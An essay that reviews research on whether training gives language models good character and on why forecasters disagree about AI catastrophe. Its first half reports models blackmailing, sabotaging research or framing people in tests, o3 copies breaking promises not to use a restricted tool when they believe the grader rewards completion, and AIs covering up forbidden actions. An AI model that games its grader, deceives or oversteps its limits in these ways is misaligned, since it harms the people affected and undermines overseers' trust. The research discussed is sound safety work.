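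There is good evidence that training can improve a model's character. Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models and other companies' models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one test, an AI agent learned that an employee was having an affair and was about to wipe it, and some models blackmailed him. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues investigated the cause and tried several remedies in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026).

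They considered whether rewards had taught the models to do this, but concluded that the main problem was a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations. A model working as an agent therefore relied on what it had learned from text and treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. So imitation, which Byrnes credits for the niceness of LLMs, apparently also caused some of their worst behaviour.

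The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests that tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI explains its ethical reasons | 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of those examples | 1% |
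| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing dilemmas | About 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour helped much less than training on examples that included good reasons. The result from training on examples of advice is the most encouraging, because the AI in those examples never faces a temptation itself. For instance, a person asks whether to break a rule for a worthwhile goal, and the AI helps them think it through. This training also produced the best overall result on a broader test of misbehaviour, which suggests it changed more than the model's response to one kind of scenario.

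But the advice had to be good. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In separate experiments, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

Those improvements lasted through further RL, but that RL was meant to make the model harmless. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating, so their results don't answer Byrnes's main worry about RL. They also found that a model answered differently when asked what Claude believed than when asked what it believed itself. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, which had a blackmail rate of zero.

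*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives optimists more support. AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Developers evidently have good tools for reducing problems they can measure, but a model that behaved well only when someone was measuring would also score well.

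Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also noted that AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

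The two accounts are compatible. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on scenarios like the blackmail test, and it almost stopped blackmailing people. But in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Good character can carry over to new situations, as the advice experiment suggests, but developers can't assume it will.

### Models that follow the grader

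A model may behave well because it shares its developers' aims or because it expects approval from its grader, the system that scores its outputs. Both motives lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated them by giving models false beliefs about the grader.

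The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one RL run. None had received safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse.

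They then gave each copy a coding task that required a restricted tool, and made it promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The table shows how often the copies broke their promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 9% is as worrying as the 87%. When both versions believed the grader rewarded honesty, the later one kept its promise more often. A safety test that made the grader's preference obvious would therefore have rated the later version more trustworthy, although its honesty depended far more on what it expected the grader to reward.

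The team ran similar experiments on harmless choices of programming style. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, describes how they taught one copy of a model that the grader preferred one way of writing code and another authority preferred the alternative. They taught a second copy the reverse. As reinforcement learning went on, the models increasingly followed the grader. Their preferences changed much less when the choice was between other authorities, such as users and a fictional EU law, so they weren't simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

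These results fit Byrnes's view that RL can weaken the motives a model learned from text, but safety training might have reduced the effect before o3's release, and RL with verifiable rewards doesn't always produce it. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect with an open model, Olmo 3, and didn't find it. The study was a course project, and Olmo probably had much less RL than o3, but its result is a reason not to generalise from one training run.

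A model can follow the grader without plotting to take over the world. If it cares only about its score on the current task, it may have little reason to make long-term plans. Another model might seek approval to avoid modification, or to gain influence it could use later. Højmark and colleagues' method doesn't distinguish between these motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that people who find reward-seeking plausible should also consider a wider range of similar motives, which carry different risks.

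Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring what makes traits more common during RL. It predicts that more varied training with the same amount of compute will favour strategies that work across many environments, such as trying to please the grader. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, also suggested that enough variety could make reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare at the start.

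A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose each round of training doubles the strength of any habit that earns a reward. Over 20 rounds of one task, a trick that works only on that task doubles 20 times, and so does the general habit of working out what the grader rewards, so their relative strength stays the same. If the 20 rounds are instead split evenly over ten tasks, each with a different trick, each trick doubles only twice, while the general habit still doubles 20 times. The general habit then strengthens by a factor of 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, relative to each trick, so it would end up stronger even if it had started 100,000 times weaker.

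Kutasov and colleagues found that more varied safety training made good behaviour spread further. Varied training can also reward honesty in every environment, as long as lying is never rewarded more. Training becomes dangerous when it rewards pleasing the grader more consistently than doing what the developers intended.

### If LLMs do become AGI

People who expect LLMs to become AGI can therefore be alarmed without accepting Byrnes's forecast of a new design. RL now uses most training compute, and rewards may shape the AGI they expect much more than they shaped the polite chatbots of 2023. Developers may also find it harder to check such a system's motives. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

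Byrnes describes a large group of people who put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% to 50%. They mostly don't expect ruthless AI by default, and many worry at least as much about people using AI for bioterrorism or to set up dictatorships, neither of which requires an AI with bad motives.

Byrnes argues that current models' niceness wouldn't last even if LLMs became superintelligent. He thinks LLMs will never go far enough beyond human knowledge if they keep getting their abilities mostly from imitation, and that another kind of AI will. If someone changes LLMs so that they can go that far, he thinks the change must make them full consequentialists, which would make them ruthless by default.

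This argument assumes that imitation can't take models as far as superintelligence, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes that harder to take for granted. If Claude's contribution came mostly from what it had learned from text, imitation can take a model further than Byrnes expected. If it came mostly from RL, then RL can give a model remarkable abilities without turning it into the sociopath he describes, at least in mathematics.

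A commenter under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* made the related objection that human inventors pursue goals without being ruthless, because they have social instincts. An LLM might learn to do the same by imitating them, and keep human-like values as it became more capable.

Byrnes replied by imagining millions of LLMs in a sealed virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To progress as human civilisation has, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks this would have to depend on which ideas achieved their goals, since errors would otherwise build up. He also thinks the influence of human text would gradually fade.

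But the LLMs could pass on human-like values by using them to decide what to keep. People have done something like this for thousands of years, but they had the advantage that every generation was born with much the same social instincts. The LLMs in the box would have only what earlier ones had preserved. Even the commenter thought developers would probably make such a system ruthless by accident unless they were very skilled or very lucky.

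### If AGI uses a different design

Evidence from LLMs applies unevenly to a brain-like AGI. The success of Claude's advice training is probably weak evidence about such an AGI, because the training worked on a model that had already learned to imitate thoughtful people. A brain-like AGI could understand the same advice and still have no wish to follow it. The finding that rewards tend to teach a system to please its grader is more relevant, since a brain-like AGI would get all its motives from rewards. But o3 had learned from text what a grader was and why a model might want to please one, so the numbers from o3 wouldn't apply to a brain-like AGI.

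A brain-like AGI would also keep learning after its developers tested it, so it might pass their tests and later think of options they had never considered. Byrnes doubts that a weaker, trusted AI could supervise it by checking one decision in a thousand. If the AGI had spent six months planning a company, the supervisor would have to learn most of what the AGI had learned before judging even one decision.

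People are the closest existing example of a brain-like learner, and most of them aren't ruthless. If Byrnes is right about the brain, this is better evidence about later models than Claude's good behaviour, because it shows that rewards can produce real kindness. He thinks the genome produces it with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code. Developers could write such code directly, whereas evolution could influence people's behaviour only by shaping their innate drives. This is one reason he is less pessimistic than Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known AI pessimists. But nobody yet knows what the code should be, and Byrnes warns that the takeoff he expects would leave little time to find out by trial and error.

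His claim that a brain-like AGI would start with no human-like kindness also assumes that developers would train it from scratch. If they instead added a brain-like learning method to an existing LLM, the resulting system would start with the habits the LLM had learned from people. Those habits might guide its later learning, or they might fade as it gained experience of its own.

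## Why debate and evidence have not brought the two sides together

Most of the arguments about AI risk have been public for years. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who study them carefully end up closer together. After eight weeks of debate, its worried forecasters estimated the risk at 20% and its sceptical forecasters at 0.12%.

### Eight weeks of debate

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The project recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the worried experts. The participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video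 calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31.

The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate may not have caused even this much change. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

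The two sides understood each other's arguments and could summarise them well. They also agreed on more than a reader would guess from the headline numbers.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields of cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
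| AI replaces people as the main force that determines the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Both groups expected something close to AGI this century. They disagreed about what would come after it: how long AI would take to become far better than people at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Learning that LLMs would become AGI might make these sceptics expect it sooner, but most already expected it eventually. The date could still matter to them, because an AGI built in 2030 might be much more dangerous than one built in 2090.

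Many of the sceptics thought the risk was worryingly high even by their own estimates, and one wrote that governments should respond to a 1% chance of most people dying in the same way as they would to a 25% chance.

### How to score a crux

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by its "value of information", or how much someone expects the answer to change their belief.

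In their example, a worried participant thinks there is a 25% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance that some event will happen by 2030. If it happens, the participant's estimate will fall to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the estimate will rise to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, has to equal the current estimate:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If it came to anything else, the participant would have a reason to change the estimate today.

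To see how useful this question is, compare it with asking an oracle whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The uncertainty in a probability *p*, measured in bits, is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A participant whose estimate is 25% has 0.811 bits of uncertainty, and would have 0.769 bits on average after learning the answer in 2030. The question would therefore remove about 5% of the uncertainty, whereas the oracle would remove all of it. In a matching example for a sceptic whose estimate is 1%, an event with a 20% chance would raise the estimate to 3.37% if it happened and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't. Learning the outcome would remove about 9% of the sceptic's uncertainty on average. At least half the participants in each group had a question about as informative as these.

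But the best questions for one group were usually poor ones for the other. The worried group mostly wanted to know how alignment research would go. The sceptics wanted to see whether anyone developed new lethal technologies, or whether real AI systems tried to seize power in harmful ways. Progress in many AI abilities, and AI's effects on the economy over the next few years, would do little to change either group's views.

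Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how far each answer would bring the two sides together. The best question by this measure was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Sceptics would worry more if this happened, and the worried group would worry somewhat less if years passed without it. For the median pair of one sceptic and one worried person, the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

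That is less discouraging than it sounds, because some of it is arithmetic. Suppose Anna puts the risk at 20%, Ben puts it at 0.12%, and both think an event has a 30% chance of happening. If it happens, Anna will go up to 34% and Ben to 0.3%. If it doesn't, Anna will drop to 14% and Ben to about 0.04%. The gap between them will probably shrink to 14 points, but it may grow to nearly 34, and the expected gap is 19.88 points, the same as now. When two people agree on how likely an event is, they can't expect the outcome to bring them closer on average. They can expect that only if they disagree about the next few years, and in an earlier tournament Rosenberg and colleagues had found that experts and superforecasters often agreed about those. So the 5% is a poor guide to how much a real surprise could change.

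Someone may also think of better questions. For *Conditional Trees*, a companion study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and gathered 75 candidate questions.

The project had several limits. The organisers chose 22 people because they disagreed, so their medians are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think, and the worried half came largely from one social network. Participants also had to predict how they would react to future events, which people may be bad at. The project took place before reasoning models, useful agents and AI's recent results in mathematics.

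The definition of catastrophe also matters. It covered extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. A world in which AI permanently ruled over billions of fairly prosperous people wouldn't count. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary roughly agreed with the worried group about extremely bad outcomes but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely. The commenter found the emphasis on extinction misleading.

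### What larger surveys add

Surveys can reach more people, but respondents don't have to defend their answers for eight weeks. A 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them researchers. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a similar result from 111 people with experience in machine learning. Only 27% agreed that "existing ML paradigms can produce AGI". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.40, people in industry 2.29 and safety researchers 3.57. Field set a high bar for AGI, defining it as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

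The safety researchers' average answer falls between "neutral" and "agree". That is much less certain than Byrnes's impression that over 95% of his field see LLMs as on a smooth path to superintelligence. But only about ten safety researchers answered, and most came through a fellowship that Field belonged to. Only 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and their answers predate the breakthroughs of 2026.

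Field found that beliefs about risk formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that the risks were overstated, that future systems wouldn't have goals of their own, and that someone could always switch them off. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AI to develop drives for control and self-preservation. Field's diagram of the most strongly correlated beliefs doesn't include views on whether existing methods can produce AGI. Those views are only loosely tied to worry about AI. For example, LeCun and Byrnes both think LLMs won't become AGI, but according to Field, LeCun puts the risk of catastrophe at effectively zero, while Byrnes thinks it is higher than 50%.

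Field also found that the least worried people knew the least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all benefit from gaining resources and staying switched on. Field suggests that better explanations would help. They might, but worried people are also more likely to read about safety. And the sceptics in the 2023 debate spent 80 hours on the arguments and learned to summarise them, but their estimates stayed near 0.1%.

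The LEAP survey of April and May 2026 is better evidence about whether people change their minds, because it followed some of the same people over time. In mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had asked them how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Nine months later the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of these participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer. The rest moved in opposite directions over the same nine months, with 15% going up and 11% going down.

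The superforecasters also expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did, with a median forecast of 2047 compared with 2050. Superforecasters are known for doubting that AI will cause a catastrophe, but evidently their doubt doesn't come from expecting AGI later than the experts do.

The panellists were predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, so their answers are not direct forecasts of when it will arrive. The institute had earlier misreported the answers to a similar question. According to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, it first presented the panel's figures for slow, moderate and rapid progress as the chances of each scenario, then corrected its report because they were predictions of how many panellists would choose each one. The 23% for rapid progress is therefore only a rough substitute for a probability.

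People can agree about policy without agreeing on how large the risk is. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could want that, and so could someone who puts it at 25%.

### Definitions that fit any outcome

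Suppose a company builds AGI in 2031 by taking an LLM, retraining it every night on the day's work and connecting it to a world model that learned from video. Greenblatt could count this as an LLM scaling to AGI, since training started from one. LeCun could credit the world model. Byrnes could say that the learning happened in the retraining program, not in the LLM. All three would feel vindicated, and none would have a reason to reconsider anything else they believed about AI.

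"AGI" is just as flexible. The State of AI Report, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes every autumn, ended its October 2026 predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that nobody will be able to grade this prediction because the report doesn't define AGI, even though the report grades its own predictions. It judged that two of its ten predictions from the year before had come true, five had partly come true and three had failed. LEAP's median of 2050 is 23 years later than 2027, but the two forecasts may not conflict, since the report doesn't say what it means by AGI.

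At the other extreme, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) required AI to do nearly all valuable tasks at or below the cost of a human, and explicitly excluded an expensive superhuman AGI. Someone could accept its estimate and still expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 that only a few companies could afford. Such a system might be dangerous long before it cost as little as a human.

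The wording of a question can change researchers' forecasts more than a year of AI news does. In October 2023, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to outperform people at every task without help, which was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close, but they are 69 years apart. That gap is about five times the shift in the task forecast between the two surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

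People also change what it would take to worry them. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that even his most sceptical colleagues would once have agreed on two signs that together would mean it was time to panic. AI agents would break out of containment and hack websites together, and AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems (seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize). Aaronson thinks both have now happened, and he compares the sceptics' response to a shell game, because after each achievement they decide that it was never the one that counted.

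Moving a threshold can be honest. Many people thought a machine would need general intelligence to win at chess, and they were right to drop that idea once Deep Blue won without it. Someone could similarly have learned in 2026 that difficult mathematics needs less general ability than it seemed. But a person who keeps moving the threshold for this reason should become less confident that the next one is the important one, and should probably worry somewhat before AI reaches it.

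### Different futures from the same trend

Even people who agree on definitions can make different forecasts from the same graph. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say their forecasts used to depend on METR's time horizons. They found that people disagreed strongly about whether the horizon would keep doubling at a steady rate or an increasing one, and that this disagreement could lead to "vastly different predictions".

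The table starts from METR's figure of 27 hours and compares a constant doubling time of 3.6 months with one that shrinks by 10% after every doubling.

| | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 270 hours | 2,700 hours | 28,000 hours |
| Doubling time shrinks by 10% each time | 390 hours | 37,000 hours | No limit |

After a year the two forecasts differ by a factor of 1.4, which is less than the 2.3-fold error that METR's human timings alone could cause. A year of new measurements might therefore not show which camp's forecast is right, even though after three years one of them predicts an infinite time horizon. Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, partly because nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace those programmers, or whether any finite horizon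 would be enough.

Sometimes people give the same forecast for incompatible reasons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some panellists attribute high company valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble. Others expect AI agents to greatly raise companies' revenue without extra staff. If valuations stayed high for another year, both groups could take that as confirmation of their view.

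Byrnes's position is especially hard to test in this way. He expects LLMs to become better tools and the dangerous algorithm to stay obscure until shortly before takeoff. If he is right, the world will look for years almost the same as it would if LLMs had levelled off and there were nothing to fear.

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about the near future, and Patel reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. But the outcome would be only modest evidence for either view. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an explosion in AI's abilities before 2029 at 50%, and Erdil puts it at 20%. If it happened, that would favour Kokotajlo's view by a factor of about 2.5 (50% ÷ 20%). If it didn't, that would favour Erdil's by a factor of 1.6 (80% ÷ 50%). The timing also wouldn't settle their disagreements about how well AI systems that far outnumbered and outthought people would treat people, or how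 much it means that current systems are mostly nice.

### Theory, precedent and trusted peers

The two groups in the 2023 debate also started from different precedents. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. The worried group thought first of what happens when a more intelligent species arrives, as when humans helped wipe out large mammals on most continents.

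They also differed over how far to trust an argument with many steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for predicting the future, and said they would be moved by demonstrations of dangerous behaviour in real systems. This is a sensible rule for most subjects, but it works badly if the first convincing demonstration comes too late, as Byrnes expects. The worried group trusted long arguments more, but a chain of plausible steps can lead to an absurd conclusion when there are no observations to correct it along the way.

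Long arguments are used to reassure people as well as to worry them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached their figure of under 1% by listing the steps AGI would require and multiplying their probabilities. This method helps explain how intelligent people can differ a hundredfold. Suppose catastrophe requires ten things to be true. Someone who gives each a 90% chance should put the total at 35% (0.9¹⁰), and someone who gives each 60% should put it at 0.6% (0.6¹⁰). Their totals differ by a factor of nearly 60, even though their disagreement about any one step might seem modest.

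The calculation also shows why winning one argument changes so little. If the second person is completely persuaded about one step and moves from 60% to 90%, their total rises from 0.6% to 0.9%. Whether LLMs can become AGI may be one such step. The calculation is too simple, because the steps may depend on one another and other routes to catastrophe may skip some of them. But anyone who reasons roughly this way has to be persuaded about several steps before their estimate changes much.

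Few people have time to work through ten steps, so they also look at what others think. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people would take a trusted colleague's change of view as a sign of important new evidence. That is reasonable, but people can easily count the same evidence more than once. If ten colleagues all change their minds because of the same result, there is still only one new piece of evidence. A group can also keep its view for years because everyone in it is waiting for someone else to change first.

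Past forecasting accuracy doesn't show which side to trust. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute graded forecasts that 169 people had made in 2022 on 38 questions that could be answered by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, and both underestimated AI progress. Experts could still be much more or much less accurate than superforecasters about 2100.

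The result can also depend on whose forecasts are graded. Todd looked mostly at numerical forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had been too cautious. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the loudest public predictions instead. By September it had settled five of them, and only one had come true, the prediction that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Both tallies can be right, because people who make loud predictions are not typical forecasters. But a reader who already thinks AI is overhyped will find the Ledger's tally much more convincing than Todd's.

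Each side also has reasons to dismiss the other's authorities. In a discussion under *The case for AGI by 2030*, one person suspects that the heads of technology companies keep moving their predictions so that the breakthrough is always the same distance away. Another replies that the superforecasters of 2022 deserve little weight, because they made their estimates before ChatGPT, were badly wrong about computing power and had earned their reputation on short-term political questions. These points are all fair, but someone who accepts them all has hardly any experts left to rely on and will probably go back to their own opinion.

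### The odds on a Millennium Prize problem

In 2025 many people said that solving a famous open problem would be a real test of AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), the median expert of 339 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The experts were badly split over whether this would happen by 2030, with a quarter giving it at least a 50% chance and another quarter giving it 10% or less.

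Others were more doubtful. According to Todd, the median forecast in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that progress in mathematics would be much faster, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Todd, who is usually on the optimistic side, gave a 7% chance by December 2027.

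In September 2026, an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow.

If the median expert's 60% was spread evenly over the years to 2040, it implied a chance of only about 8% by the end of 2026, so the event was a big surprise and should have changed some minds. The optimistic quarter of the panel gave at least even odds by 2030, which implies about an 18% chance by the end of 2026. The pessimistic quarter gave 10% or less by 2030, which implies about 3%. The event was therefore about six times as likely on the optimistic view, and an expert who had thought the two views equally likely should now give the optimistic one a probability of about 86%.

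But that is a view about AI and mathematics. The surprise changes a person's estimate of catastrophe only if it also changes several other beliefs, and the person can stop revising at any of them. Todd says he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having real insight. Someone who still believes in the gap can place it elsewhere. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, thinks there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or discover new fields of mathematics. Byrnes can say that proofs are unusually easy to check. Ord and Byrnes are probably both correct, and neither has to change his forecast about risk.

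Even fully persuading a sceptic to expect rapid AI progress might not bring the two sides much closer. LEAP's experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress. A sceptic who started at 0.12% and made the same fivefold increase would reach 0.6%, still far below the worried group's 20%.

### Patel's change of mind

Some people do change their forecasts a lot. Paul Christiano was already worried, but in September he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). On a November podcast, he gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, there would be a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, and a 50% chance of disaster if developers pressed ahead as fast as they could (Mowshowitz,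 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

Patel's case is more useful for this dispute because he had spent a year and a half arguing that LLMs lacked something important and had doubted that they could find it on their own. On 13 November 2026 he said that AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and that AI at least as good as the best experts in every field would follow by 2030.

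Patel still did not think LLMs could learn. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, a critic suggested that anyone with a real job could see how limited the models were. Patel replied that he had been one of the main people saying so, and that it was still "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work.

He changed his mind about how much learning AI research requires. He had watched models that couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 go on to solve a Millennium Prize problem. He replied to Ord that they had done so without being able to ask powerful questions. This is a serious limitation in mathematics, where people want new concepts more than a long list of proofs. He thinks AI companies want almost the reverse. They need training methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why, and they can find out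 whether a method works by trying it.

So enormous persistence in combining known ideas may be worth more in AI research than in mathematics. Patel's example is the transformer. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that people could have invented it two years earlier, because others had already seen what attention, its central mechanism, was good for. If most breakthroughs are like this, a missing ability to form new concepts won't delay them much, but it might delay the missing learning algorithm if that is more like the theory that took mathematicians decades to build.

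He also had evidence from inside the companies, including METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had doubled in speed. Anthropic said that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the researchers who used AI most had increased their daily spending on coding agents from about $1,000 to over $7,000 in a single summer. This evidence shows that researchers find the models useful. It is weaker evidence that models can invent a learning method, and the experiments in which they failed to match SDPO suggest that they can't.

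Patel therefore kept his answer to the technical question but dropped an assumption about what followed from it. That may be easier than conceding a point he had long argued in public. A debate about whether LLMs can really learn might never have produced this change, because his opponents would have been attacking the part of his view that he still holds.

It isn't clear how much of Patel's change in view came from the evidence and how much from the people he talked to. He says he had been debating the question with people on and off his podcast, and he thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on large parts of the essay. They may have shown him good evidence that he had missed. But other people saw the same proofs and company reports that autumn, and Erdil's median for full automation was still 2040.
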